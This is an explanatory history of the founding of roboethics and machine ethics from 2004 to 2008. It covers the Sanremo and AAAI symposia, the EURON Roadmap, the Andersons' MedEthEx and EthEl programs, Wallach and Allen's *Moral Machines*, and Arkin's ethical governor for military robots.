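# The beginnings of machine ethics and roboethics, 2004 to 2008

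## What did roboethics and machine ethics set out to study, and how did they begin?

Roboethics and machine ethics are academic fields that took shape between 2004 and 2008, and both deal with the ethics of robots and autonomous software. Roboethics is the applied ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines ethical principles, or a way of finding them, so that the machines can guide their own behaviour. For example, if a robot reminds an elderly woman to take her pills, someone working in roboethics would ask whether her family should watch her through its camera, and who is responsible for the harm if it fails. Someone working in machine ethics would ask what the robot should do when she refuses the pills, and how to turn the answer into a program.

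The case for a separate field of machine ethics rests on autonomy. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and his wife Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped to organise the field's founding symposium. Their 2011 collection, *Machine Ethics*, illustrates the point with vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary one, so rules for the person are enough, whereas a Roomba finds its own way. Even so, an autonomous machine doesn't always need to weigh ethical factors itself. The designers of a cash machine can foresee what it might do and build in safeguards beforehand, but the designers of an eldercare robot cannot foresee every situation it will meet, so the Andersons think the robot has to weigh the ethically important factors itself.

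Gianmarco Veruggio, the Italian roboticist who coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, later divided the field into three levels. The division appeared in March 2011, well after the founding meetings, in *Roboethics*, an introduction by Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos to a special issue of an engineering magazine. At the first level, roboethics proper, people reflect on how robots affect human dignity, rights and the law, much as bioethicists reflect on medicine. At the second, which includes machine ethics, designers write a code of conduct into the robot's software so that it behaves acceptably around people. The third level is a robot's own morality, which would require a conscience, freedom to choose and a full grasp of the consequences. Veruggio and colleagues call this level speculative. They count only a robot of that kind as a moral agent and consider all others tools, whose makers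 are morally responsible for what they do.

In this scheme machine ethics depends on roboethics, since people must work out what a robot may do before anyone can program it. The Andersons, by contrast, regard rules for human users as "just one more domain of applied human ethics" and think the new work starts when the machine makes the decision. In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, Veruggio and Operto describe two schools, and Veruggio denies that his own has anything to do with an "ethical chip" in a robot's hardware.

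### Forerunners

Both fields had precursors. Isaac Asimov published his Three Laws of Robotics in a 1942 story. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) asked what top-level instructions a free-ranging robot should have, and considered Asimov's laws first.

In 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Hall (2000) was more optimistic in *Ethics for Machines*, arguing that computers would eventually do anything a human can, so people should teach them their responsibilities. The same year, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and J. Zinser published "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent". Allen and Wendell Wallach later used the term "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot or program that takes moral considerations into account when making decisions.

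That paper came about partly by chance. Allen (2010) recalled in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that a leading figure in AI had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including ethical behaviour in machines. An AI journal had just invited Allen to write for it. Allen was a philosopher of science and mind who worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken postgraduate courses in computer science. He was not an ethicist, so he went to Varner, who was. He began with the technical question of whether a machine could compute an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's. The paper is also the source of the "Moral Turing Test". According to Anderson and Anderson, a machine passes if it answers ethical dilemmas correctly and can justify its answers.

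### The Sanremo symposium

Roboethics began publicly with the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Villa Nobel in Sanremo. Veruggio's association, Scuola di Robotica (the "School of Robotics", in Genoa), led the work. Its partners were the Arts Lab, Paolo Dario's engineering laboratory at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, and the theological institute of the Pontificia Accademia della Santa Croce in Rome, under José Maria Galvan. Galvan was involved because he had spoken on "technoethics", the ethical dimension of technology, at a workshop on humanoid robots in Japan in 2001. *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) traced that idea to Galvan's collaboration with Dario.

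Scuola di Robotica's closing report, *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), lists the guests. Hirochika Inoue, one of the "fathers" of Japanese humanoid robots, led the Japanese delegation, and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology came from the United States. Jurists, sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers joined the roboticists. The programme, which IRI's *Outreach initiative* summarises, ran from "AI and Ethics" through "Robots helping Humans" to "Robots beyond Humans". The organisers wrote the report themselves, and it covers patrons, telegrams and television crews more fully than the participants' arguments. It remains interesting for its record of the last few minutes of the final round table, when two people who could draw on an organisation's budget and members offered to take the subject further. Kazuo Tanie, president of the Robotics and Automation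 Society of the IEEE (the international engineers' association), proposed a committee on the subject within the society. Henrik Christensen, who coordinated the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), proposed a workshop.

For what people thought, the best evidence is a classification by the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, which Veruggio reported the following year. Cerqui found three attitudes in the two days of debate:

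- Some had no interest in ethics. They regarded their work as strictly technical and did not think it gave them any social or moral responsibility.
- Some cared about short-term questions, which they put in terms of "good" and "bad". Robots should respect social conventions, help the elderly and so on.
- Some cared about long-term questions such as the digital divide between rich and poor countries, or between young and old. They wondered whether the industrialised countries ought to develop robotics differently so that it would be of more use to the South.

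Veruggio gives no figures for how many people held each view, so we can't tell from the list which views were common. In the 2005 version, he cautions that the short-term group's "good" and "bad" are relative because they reflect the present values of the industrialised countries. He left this caution out when he reprinted the list in 2006. "Long-term" also has an unusual meaning here: it refers to fairness across the world and between generations, not to machines that outgrow human control, which Joy had written about.

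### The IEEE committee and the Barcelona workshop

In 2004, following Tanie's proposal, the Robotics and Automation Society set up a Technical Committee on Roboethics. Its members were Dario, Arkin and Tanie, who had all contributed to the Sanremo meeting. IEEE-RAS's *Robot Ethics* describes its purpose as providing a framework for raising the ethical questions that robotics research prompts. The committee's opening declaration, as IRI quotes it, named the preservation of human integrity and the unintended use of research results in war. The society's page now calls it the Technical Committee on Robot Ethics, although Veruggio uses "robot ethics" for the rival school, which suggests that the vocabulary is still loose.

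The committee held its first workshop in Barcelona on 18 April 2005, during the IEEE's International Conference on Robotics and Automation. Veruggio argued there that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events", after which a shocked public in many countries demanded a halt or strict controls. Roboticists, he argued, still had time to address the ethics of their work before such events occurred. The topics he proposed were mostly social and economic: lost jobs, dependence on household robots, attention in surgery shifting from the patient to the technology, patents that might make robots too expensive for many people, cheaper wars, and legal responsibility for what a robot does or fails to do.

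In February 2004, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed the World Robot Declaration, which he also counted as a step towards roboethics. That is generous, because the declaration reads more like an industry's hopes for its products than like ethics. It promises that next-generation robots will be partners of human beings, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. It also calls for the "promotion of public acceptability of robots".

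### The EURON Roadmap

Christensen's offer took longer to carry out. In 2005 EURON funded the workshop, which it called the Roboethics Atelier, and at Barcelona Veruggio announced it for Rome in October of that year. It was instead held in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006, according to the title page of its main product, the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006). Veruggio and Operto give the same place and dates.

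Release 1.1 of the Roadmap came out in July 2006. The document is 42 pages long and draws on contributions from more than 50 scientists and technologists. After chapters on ethical theory and existing codes of conduct, it covers eight kinds of robotics: humanoids, factory production, household robots and intelligent homes, networked robots, outdoor robots, health care, the military, and education and entertainment. For each, it lists benefits and problems and makes a few recommendations.

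The advice on humanoids is the most concrete. Operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly. A robot should carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box and a serial number like a car's, and it should encrypt the personal data it collects. The other recommendations are less specific. Industrial robots will eliminate jobs, so governments should retrain workers; robot toys may confuse children, so psychologists should monitor them. The contributors don't weigh benefits against problems or explain what to do when they conflict, but they do raise some problems repeatedly. They list unpredictable behaviour as a problem for humanoids, homes, networks and military robots, and liability for a robot's misdeeds comes up under three of those four headings.

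Veruggio's Roadmap looked ahead only a decade, so he considered consciousness, free will, emotions and the rights of robots premature. It was not a survey of robotics, nor a declaration of principles, which a workshop had no mandate to issue. Most importantly, it excluded the artificial ethics of the robot. Veruggio knew of papers on giving moral values to robots' decisions but deliberately set them aside. He argued that the conditions for building ethics into control systems would be missing unless roboethics was first firmly rooted in society, but he didn't support this claim further. The boundary was less firm in 2006 than his later statements suggest, since the Roadmap lists as an open question whether roboethics is the ethics of robots or of robotics scientists.

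Coverage could be thin, as it was for war. Veruggio gave military robots as one of the problems urgent enough to justify putting human ethics first, yet they take up about one page. That page lists unemotional behaviour, "potentially more ethical than humans", among the benefits, and Arkin would soon build an entire robot design around this idea.

Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, presented the Roadmap's main points to a wider academic audience that December. The Roadmap ends by proposing a special interest group inside EURON, a place on the agenda of the European Group on Ethics, and a community modelled on the bioethics committees. Veruggio noted in it that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet had to deal with any dramatic case. The contributors wanted to start before one occurred, so they had to work from forecasts.

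### The AAAI symposium of 2005

Machine ethics held its own founding meeting in the United States in 2005. It was one of eight symposia that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran in Arlington, Virginia, from 4 to 6 November. AAAI (2005) lists the chairs as Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen. The symposium was planned as part of a small research grant from the US National Science Foundation. The investigators promised two prototype programs, a position paper and a symposium in the award abstract, on TREA's *SGER* page. The work would address a subject that had worried people since the early twentieth century but had received little serious scientific study.

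The organisers made their case for the field in the abstract that AAAI published with the papers. Earlier research on technology and ethics had asked how people use machines responsibly, and occasionally how people ought to treat machines. In both cases, only humans did any ethical reasoning. The organisers argued that machines were becoming more autonomous and their behaviour had ethical consequences, so it was time to add "an ethical dimension to at least some machines". They also argued that machine ethics could calm the public, since the idea of autonomous machines without ethics was arguably at the root of all fear of machine intelligence. Finally, it could expose faults in ethical theories, because programming a theory requires spelling out details that philosophers can leave vague.

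The reason about fear is a sweeping guess about public opinion, since people may also fear losing their jobs or how the machines' owners will use them. The benefit to philosophy is easier to defend. It would hold even if no robot ever made a moral decision unsupervised, because people can also learn something about a theory from a failed attempt to program it.

AAAI (2005) lists nineteen contributions and a preface in the volume of papers. Several contributors had built or designed systems. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) picked out a program that learned to balance duties in cases of informed consent, a mechanised logic of obligation, a neural network for judging cases and a tool for case-based analysis. Others wrote on Asimov's laws, the legal status of non-biological machines, or a household robot that would run on utilitarian principles. The organisers also included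 sceptics. Steve Torrance argued that a full ethical agent has to be organic, because only organic beings are genuinely sentient. Bill Hibbard complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that the organisers had turned down his paper on superintelligent machines and offered him a poster instead.

### The special issue of 2006

The field reached a larger readership with the July/August 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The Andersons edited the issue, which included eight articles on machine ethics. In *Guest Editors' Introduction*, Anderson and Anderson (2006) set the goal of creating a machine whose decisions follow an acceptable ethical principle or set of principles. They wrote that ethicists were moving towards consensus on how to behave in ethical dilemmas, and that people working in machine ethics would codify the results.

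In the same issue, Allen and colleagues used examples of ordinary machines to make the case for urgency. Driverless trains already ran at airports and on some city lines. Allen and colleagues asked whether the system running an out-of-control train should take into account that five railway workers were on one track and a child was on the other. The trains of 2006 could not do this; they were "ethically oblivious". In a smaller example, Allen was driving from Texas to California when a credit card company's computer flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious and blocked his card at a petrol pump. A human clerk fixed the problem over the telephone. Nobody was hurt, but an automated medical system could refuse somebody an operation in much the same way.

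Allen and colleagues' main argument was that roboethics is not enough. Hundreds of engineers at different companies build the components of a modern system, and there may be no person or group who fully understands how the whole will respond to a new input. Even conscientious engineers cannot settle in advance what they cannot predict, so the machine needs some capacity to assess its own options. The argument is good as far as it goes, but it equally supports the conclusion that people should not hand such decisions to machines they cannot predict. Allen and colleagues conceded part of this when they wrote that, if artificial moral agents turned out to have clear limits, the right response would be more human intervention in the machines' decisions.

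They were also less confident than the Andersons that there was a consensus to codify. They observed that engineers are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that moral behaviour has no clear task specification and people disagree considerably about moral matters.

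## How was a machine supposed to reason about right and wrong?

A machine can affect people for good or ill without doing any ethical reasoning, so people in machine ethics first had to say what kind of machine they wanted. Many of them borrowed a classification from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

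- An ethical impact agent helps or harms people, whether or not anyone intended it to. Robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, for example, reduce the need for slave boys to ride the camels.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, in its design. Moor's examples include aircraft instruments that warn pilots when they are near the ground.
- An explicit ethical agent works out what to do from general principles and can resolve conflicts between them. For an example Moor had to turn to fiction, and chose Asimov's robots.
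- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will, like a normal adult human.

Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, since full agents might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a goal. He didn't think an explicit agent would need consciousness or free will, because a chess program plays good chess without either. He considered computers' lack of common sense the most serious obstacle, since ethical decisions often require it. Even so, he thought a robot might do well enough in a limited setting, such as distributing aid after a hurricane.

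The Andersons also wanted explicit agents. They expected people to question a machine's decisions, and a machine that reasons from a principle can cite that principle to justify them. They thought a principle would also guide the machine in situations its programmers hadn't foreseen. But a principle that works in familiar situations can fail in new ones, as Asimov's laws show.

A robot under Asimov's Three Laws must not injure people or, by doing nothing, let them come to harm. It must also obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two rules. Moor pointed out that a robot taking the ban on harmful inaction literally might leave its owner and travel the world preventing harm to strangers. It might also obstruct its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk.

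Susan Anderson (2005) raised a different objection in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*. She discussed Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot called Andrew to take himself apart. Andrew has to obey because obedience outranks self-preservation, and he can't fight back without injuring someone. Anderson argued that a robot like Andrew would meet most of the tests that philosophers have proposed for moral standing, so it would be immoral to make him follow the laws. She thought the laws were unsatisfactory even for robots without moral standing. Adapting Kant's argument about animals, she argued that people who get used to mistreating something that resembles a human may go on to mistreat humans. That is a guess about psychology, and it is weaker for robots that don't resemble people. Moor's objection matters more to machine ethics because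 it shows that the laws could fail at their main purpose, which is to make robots behave well towards people.

Anderson recommended starting with programs that only advise people. The designers of such a program don't have to decide whether the machine has moral standing, the user can supply the facts, and the program can leave disputed cases to the user.

### Jeremy and W.D.

The Andersons and Chris Armen, a computer scientist, began with hedonistic act utilitarianism, a theory that already looked like a calculation. It holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Jeremy Bentham, one of its founders, called this "moral arithmetic", and they called their program Jeremy. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) recalled that they wanted first to show that a program could compute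 the correct action under a well-known theory.

For each possible action, the full calculation is:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over everyone affected

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, described a simpler version without duration. The user rates each person's pleasure from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable) and says how likely that outcome is, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Suppose a woman is choosing between giving a party and going to the cinema. The party would very likely give her great pleasure (2 × 0.8 = 1.6) and is somewhat likely to annoy her neighbour a little (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5), for a total of 1.1. The cinema would very likely give her moderate pleasure and wouldn't affect the neighbour, for a total of 0.8, so Jeremy would recommend the party. With two such neighbours,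 the party's total would fall to 0.6 and Jeremy would recommend the cinema.

Anderson and colleagues argued that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, because it would calculate correctly, wouldn't favour particular people, and could consider every option. That is true only if somebody supplies good estimates of pleasure, a problem they left to AI research in general. They moved on from the theory because it can allow a person to kill one unimportant individual to save five important ones.

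Anderson and colleagues preferred the theory of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed seven prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in a particular case. The duties are to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat others as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Ross left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition, but Anderson and colleagues complained that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. Instead of relying on intuition, their second program, W.D., multiplied an action's score on each duty by a weight for that duty, added up the results and compared the totals for different actions.

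### How MedEthEx learned a principle

The third program, MedEthEx, was an adviser for health workers. It used the four principles of biomedical ethics set out by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: do good (beneficence), avoid harm (nonmaleficence), be just, and respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more about it than about business or law, and partly because four duties are easier to handle than seven.

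MedEthEx dealt with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Justice plays no part in it, so each action gets three scores, for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The first two range from −2 for a serious violation of the principle to +2 for the greatest satisfaction of it. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, because the worker challenges the patient but doesn't force the treatment. Accepting the decision scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure, pain, irrational fear and the like.

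For example, a patient with an infection that will probably kill him refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it. His long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication, so his decision counts as fully autonomous. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for harm, −2 for lost benefit and +2 for autonomy, while trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1 on the same measures. According to Anderson and colleagues, the correct answer is to accept his refusal, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body.

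They trained the program on this case and three others. The table gives the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
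| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a disfiguring growth on his face, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

MedEthEx learned from these cases by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that fit a set of true and false examples. Each case supplied a true example ("accepting is better than trying again") and, with the actions reversed, a false one. The program started with the rule that every action is better than every other, which covers the false examples as well as the true ones. It then added and tightened conditions until the rule covered all four true examples and none of the false ones.

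The conditions apply to the difference between the two actions' scores. Trying again is better than accepting the decision if it scores at least 1 point higher on nonmaleficence or at least 3 points higher on beneficence, as long as it scores no more than 2 points lower on autonomy. When the decision is fully autonomous, trying again scores 3 points lower on autonomy, so the worker must accept the decision, as in the antibiotic case. This means a health worker should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

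The scores also show why W.D.'s method wouldn't work here. Suppose nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy have fixed positive weights N, B and A. Accepting is right in the antibiotic case, so 3A must be greater than 4N + 4B, and N + B must be less than three quarters of A. Trying again is right in the chemotherapy case, so 2N + 2B must be greater than 2A, and N + B must be greater than A. No weights satisfy both conditions. The designers could make a weighted sum work by giving fully autonomous decisions a much higher score, but they would then be adjusting the scale by hand to fit the answers.

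The dilemma has 18 possible cases on this scale, and the principle gave the right answer in the 14 that the program hadn't seen. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in eight of the 14 the patient's decision is fully autonomous and the answer is always to accept it. A person also has to judge whether a decision is fully autonomous, by answering the program's questions, so much of the ethical judgment is made before the program applies its principle. The test wasn't independent either, since the correct answers came from a 1989 book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist.

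The Andersons believed that nobody had stated the principle before, and offered it as evidence that machine learning could advance ethics. The principle is short enough for a doctor to read and dispute, and it is consistent with Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to help.

They then used the principle in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that could follow from missing it, the most good it could do, and how many hours each effect would take to develop. As the hours pass, EthEl raises the scores for harm and lost benefit. It reminds the patient when the principle favours reminding over staying silent. If the patient ignores the reminders, EthEl contacts the doctor once the principle favours that.

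The Andersons claimed in 2007 that EthEl just about qualified as an explicit ethical agent within its narrow domain. That same year, Moor wrote that explicit ethical robots were still "futuristic". EthEl does act on a principle, as the Andersons said, but it handles only one situation, and Moor's definition also requires an agent to handle a variety of them.

The Andersons also disagreed with other researchers about how to test such machines. Allen and colleagues described a version of the Moral Turing Test in which a judge reads pairs of actions, one by a person and one by a machine, and tries to pick out the machine. They admitted that this might set too low a standard, since people often behave badly. The Andersons wanted to compare the machine with a trained ethicist instead, including the reasons each gave. They had not yet run such a test in 2007.

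### Logic, Kant and neural networks

Others at the 2005 symposium proposed different methods. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, so that a computer could check a proof that a robot's action was permissible. They left open which ethical code the robot should follow. Tom Powers, in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), started from Kant's rule that people should act only on maxims they could will as universal laws. A machine would test the maxim behind an action for consistency and classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on examples of killing and letting die. The network gave plausible answers to new cases, but Guarini concluded that an agent also needs principles to revise its views. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki wanted household robots to collect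 opinions about behaviour from the web and follow the majority, "imitating millions, not a few".

### The framework of *Moral Machines*

Wendell Wallach, a lecturer at Yale's bioethics centre, and Colin Allen brought much of this work together in *Moral Machines*, published in November 2008. They argued that the world needs artificial moral agents, citing the American power blackout of 2003, when software at power plants began shutdowns and left people almost no time to intervene.

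Wallach and Allen compared machines on two dimensions: autonomy, meaning independence from direct human oversight, and sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A machine with little of either has only the values its designers built in, while a full moral agent has a lot of both. A machine with functional morality falls between the two. It can consider the harm it might do or the duties it might neglect, and adjust its behaviour. Machines in this middle range may have more of one quality than the other. An aircraft's autopilot has considerable autonomy but little moral sensitivity, whereas an adviser like MedEthEx has some moral sensitivity and almost no autonomy. The philosopher Peter Danielson, who reviewed their book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, liked the idea of functional morality because it doesn't rule out artificial moral agents by requiring full consciousness.

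Most of the book is about how to build such agents. In a top-down design, programmers encode an ethical theory and the machine applies it. Wallach and Allen concluded that this was "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". One reason, which Allen and colleagues had already given in 2006, is that an action has essentially limitless consequences, so a machine could never finish adding them up. Jeremy avoids this endless sum only because its user decides whom to count and which effects to include. Allen and colleagues had also observed that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none.

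In a bottom-up design, moral behaviour comes from learning or simulated evolution. Allen and colleagues doubted that this would be reliable, because moral education so often fails with children. In the book, Wallach and Allen added that an agent whose morals had evolved in a virtual world might not make good decisions in the physical one.

Wallach and Allen therefore favoured hybrids, and found a model in virtue ethics, which concerns good character more than correct rules. Designers could choose the virtues from the top down, and the machine could acquire them through practice, much as Aristotle thought people did. The Andersons had set virtue ethics aside because they held that only a machine's actions matter. They also regarded emotion largely as a weakness that stops people from following their principles, and thought that a machine could take suffering into account without feeling anything.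 Wallach and Allen thought that good judgement might depend on emotion, and devoted much of their book to research on emotions and human cognition. Neither pair could settle this disagreement with the systems of 2008. The virtue-based hybrid was also much less definite than MedEthEx, because nobody had worked out what scores, examples or tests would give a robot courage or honesty.

The Andersons complained about the book's account of their work in a post on Wallach and Allen's blog on 23 November 2008. They wrote that MedEthEx used Beauchamp and Childress's principles, whereas the book attributed the system's duties to Ross. They also denied that MedEthEx was based on the programming language Prolog, since inductive logic programming isn't tied to any language. The mistake about Ross matters because respect for autonomy, which decides half of MedEthEx's 18 cases, was never one of his duties.

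Wallach and Allen had objected that Beauchamp and Childress's principles can give conflicting advice. The Andersons' main reply was that their work started from this problem. They treated the four principles as prima facie duties, and MedEthEx learned a further principle for deciding which duty should take priority. This is a convincing defence of MedEthEx. It also suggests that the program was already a hybrid, since its designers supplied the duties and it learned from cases how to balance them. But the method still needs ethicists who agree on the cases. The Andersons accepted this, and said that it would be unwise to let machines deal with people in areas where there was no agreement.

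More broadly, Danielson thought that Wallach and Allen had given up on top-down methods too soon. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had found that judgements about runaway trolleys shared by people from diverse backgrounds fitted the principle of double effect (which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is only a side effect), and had programmed that principle in logic. People could also read the program's reasons. This is a fair counterexample to a general dismissal of top-down methods, although trolley problems come with all the relevant facts stated, unlike real emergencies.

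Danielson also objected to making autonomy part of the definition of an artificial moral agent, because doing so draws attention away from safer designs. A lift is a kind of robot train, but it poses no trolley problems because its shaft keeps people off the track. Surgical robots can work in one of the most ethically demanding settings because a surgeon controls them throughout. He would first ask whether a robot needs autonomy to do its job well.

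Finally, he questioned whether human morality was the right model. Human morality is general-purpose and treats all moral agents as equals, while a robot has a narrow job and is expendable. A robot soldier, for instance, has no right of self-defence to weigh against a civilian's life. Danielson suggested that people could learn more from their experience with dogs, which can follow some rules despite some temptations but remain their owners' responsibility. The comparison suits EthEl, which has one task and can call a doctor, but it suits military robots less well. Danielson acknowledged that they might be a special case, because a small group of soldiers could not oversee the large numbers of robots that military planners had in mind.

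## Could a military robot be built to obey the laws of war?

Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist who attended the Sanremo symposium and sat on the IEEE committee, wanted a robot to follow two existing sets of rules: the laws of war, which define whom and what soldiers may attack, and the rules of engagement, which specify when they may use force on a particular mission. He didn't try to give it general moral judgement. Danielson preferred this narrow approach over modelling robots on human morality.

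Arkin's research hypothesis, he told *The New York Times* in November 2008, was that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". The quotation now appears in advertising for his book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He told HistoryNet, a history website, that he meant future robots, not those of 2008, and that he had to bear some responsibility for the technology because he had helped create it as a young roboticist.

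The US Army Research Office paid for the work, a three-year project that began in July 2006. Arkin wrote in his final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), that the project aimed to find out what people thought about robots that could kill and to build an artificial "conscience" into a robot's controller. The US Navy funded related work, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), in which Lin, Abney and Bekey discussed functional morality and top-down and bottom-up design for military robots.

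### Why a robot might do better than a soldier

Arkin began by predicting that wars would continue and that armies would eventually use autonomous robots to fight them. He then asked whether such robots could obey the law as well as soldiers do, or better. In a later restatement, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he did not expect a robot to be perfect. He thought the project would be worthwhile if robots did better than people, because that would save civilians.

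His main evidence about people is a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. It includes these figures:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
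| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said that they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information, and 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. These figures are a rough guide to how often troops break the law, because most of them measure attitudes and people may not admit to their own misconduct. They do show that a robot wouldn't have to follow the laws of war perfectly to follow them better than human troops do.

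Arkin's first reason for thinking a military robot could obey the laws of war is that it doesn't need to defend itself. It can wait to find out whether an approaching stranger is armed, when a soldier who can't tell may shoot first, and its commander can accept losing it. Arkin said in an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, that a robot's destruction "means nothing from my perspective".

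He also argued that designers can build robots without fear or anger, and that a robot need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore information that doesn't fit what they expect. His example was the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Some believe scenario fulfilment was partly to blame. Future robots might have better sensors than people and combine information from more sources before firing. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence alone might make violations less likely.

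The point about self-defence is the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on any advance in software. The point about emotions covers only some war crimes. Arkin's list of causes also includes unclear orders and the lack of a clearly defined enemy, which could mislead a robot as easily as a soldier. He also noted that armies sometimes kill civilians because it helps them to win. He argued that this kind of thinking is alien to AI, but commanders who choose a robot's rules can still make it do what they want.

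### The 2007 design

Arkin described his design in a 2007 technical report, "Governing Lethal Behavior". The security expert Bruce Schneier called it fascinating and long, at 117 pages. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quoted Arkin's conclusion that these first steps were "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The design has four parts:

- The ethical governor checks each lethal action that the robot's control system proposes, and blocks it if the rules don't allow it.
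- Ethical behavioural control builds the rules into the control system itself, so that it proposes only lawful actions in the first place.
- The ethical adaptor changes the robot's behaviour after it has done something wrong. Arkin modelled it on guilt: a number representing guilt rises with each violation, and when it gets high enough the robot loses the use of some weapons.
- The responsibility advisor tells the operator, before the mission, who will be responsible for what the robot does. Somebody must accept that responsibility before the robot can use lethal force.

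Giving a robot guilt need not conflict with the supposed benefit of its having no emotions. Arkin objected to emotions that lead soldiers to break the rules, whereas guilt can lead people to correct their behaviour.

### How the governor decides

Arkin named the governor after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits. The governor sits between the robot's control system and its weapons. It applies prohibitions on lethal action, which come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and obligations to take lethal action, which come only from the rules of engagement. The laws of war are stored in the robot's long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. The rules for a particular mission go into its short-term memory.

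Written as a formula, the governor's rule is:

permit = A ∧ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The letters stand for the following conditions:

- A: the robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need for it, and somebody has accepted responsibility.
- D: the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, according to a threshold that people set before the mission.
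- F₁ to Fₘ: the prohibitions in force, each of which is true if it applies to the proposed action.
- O₁ to Oₙ: the obligations in force, each of which is true if it applies.
- P: the robot can attack without causing too much damage for the importance of the target.

If A and D hold, the prohibitions and obligations combine as follows:

| Does any prohibition apply? | Does any obligation apply? | Result |
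|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Suppress the action |
| Yes | No | Suppress the action |
| No | No | Suppress the action |
| No | Yes | Go on to check the damage (P) |

The absence of a prohibition is therefore not enough to let the robot fire. A single prohibition blocks the action however many obligations apply, so the robot can't weigh prohibitions against obligations the way MedEthEx weighed one duty against another.

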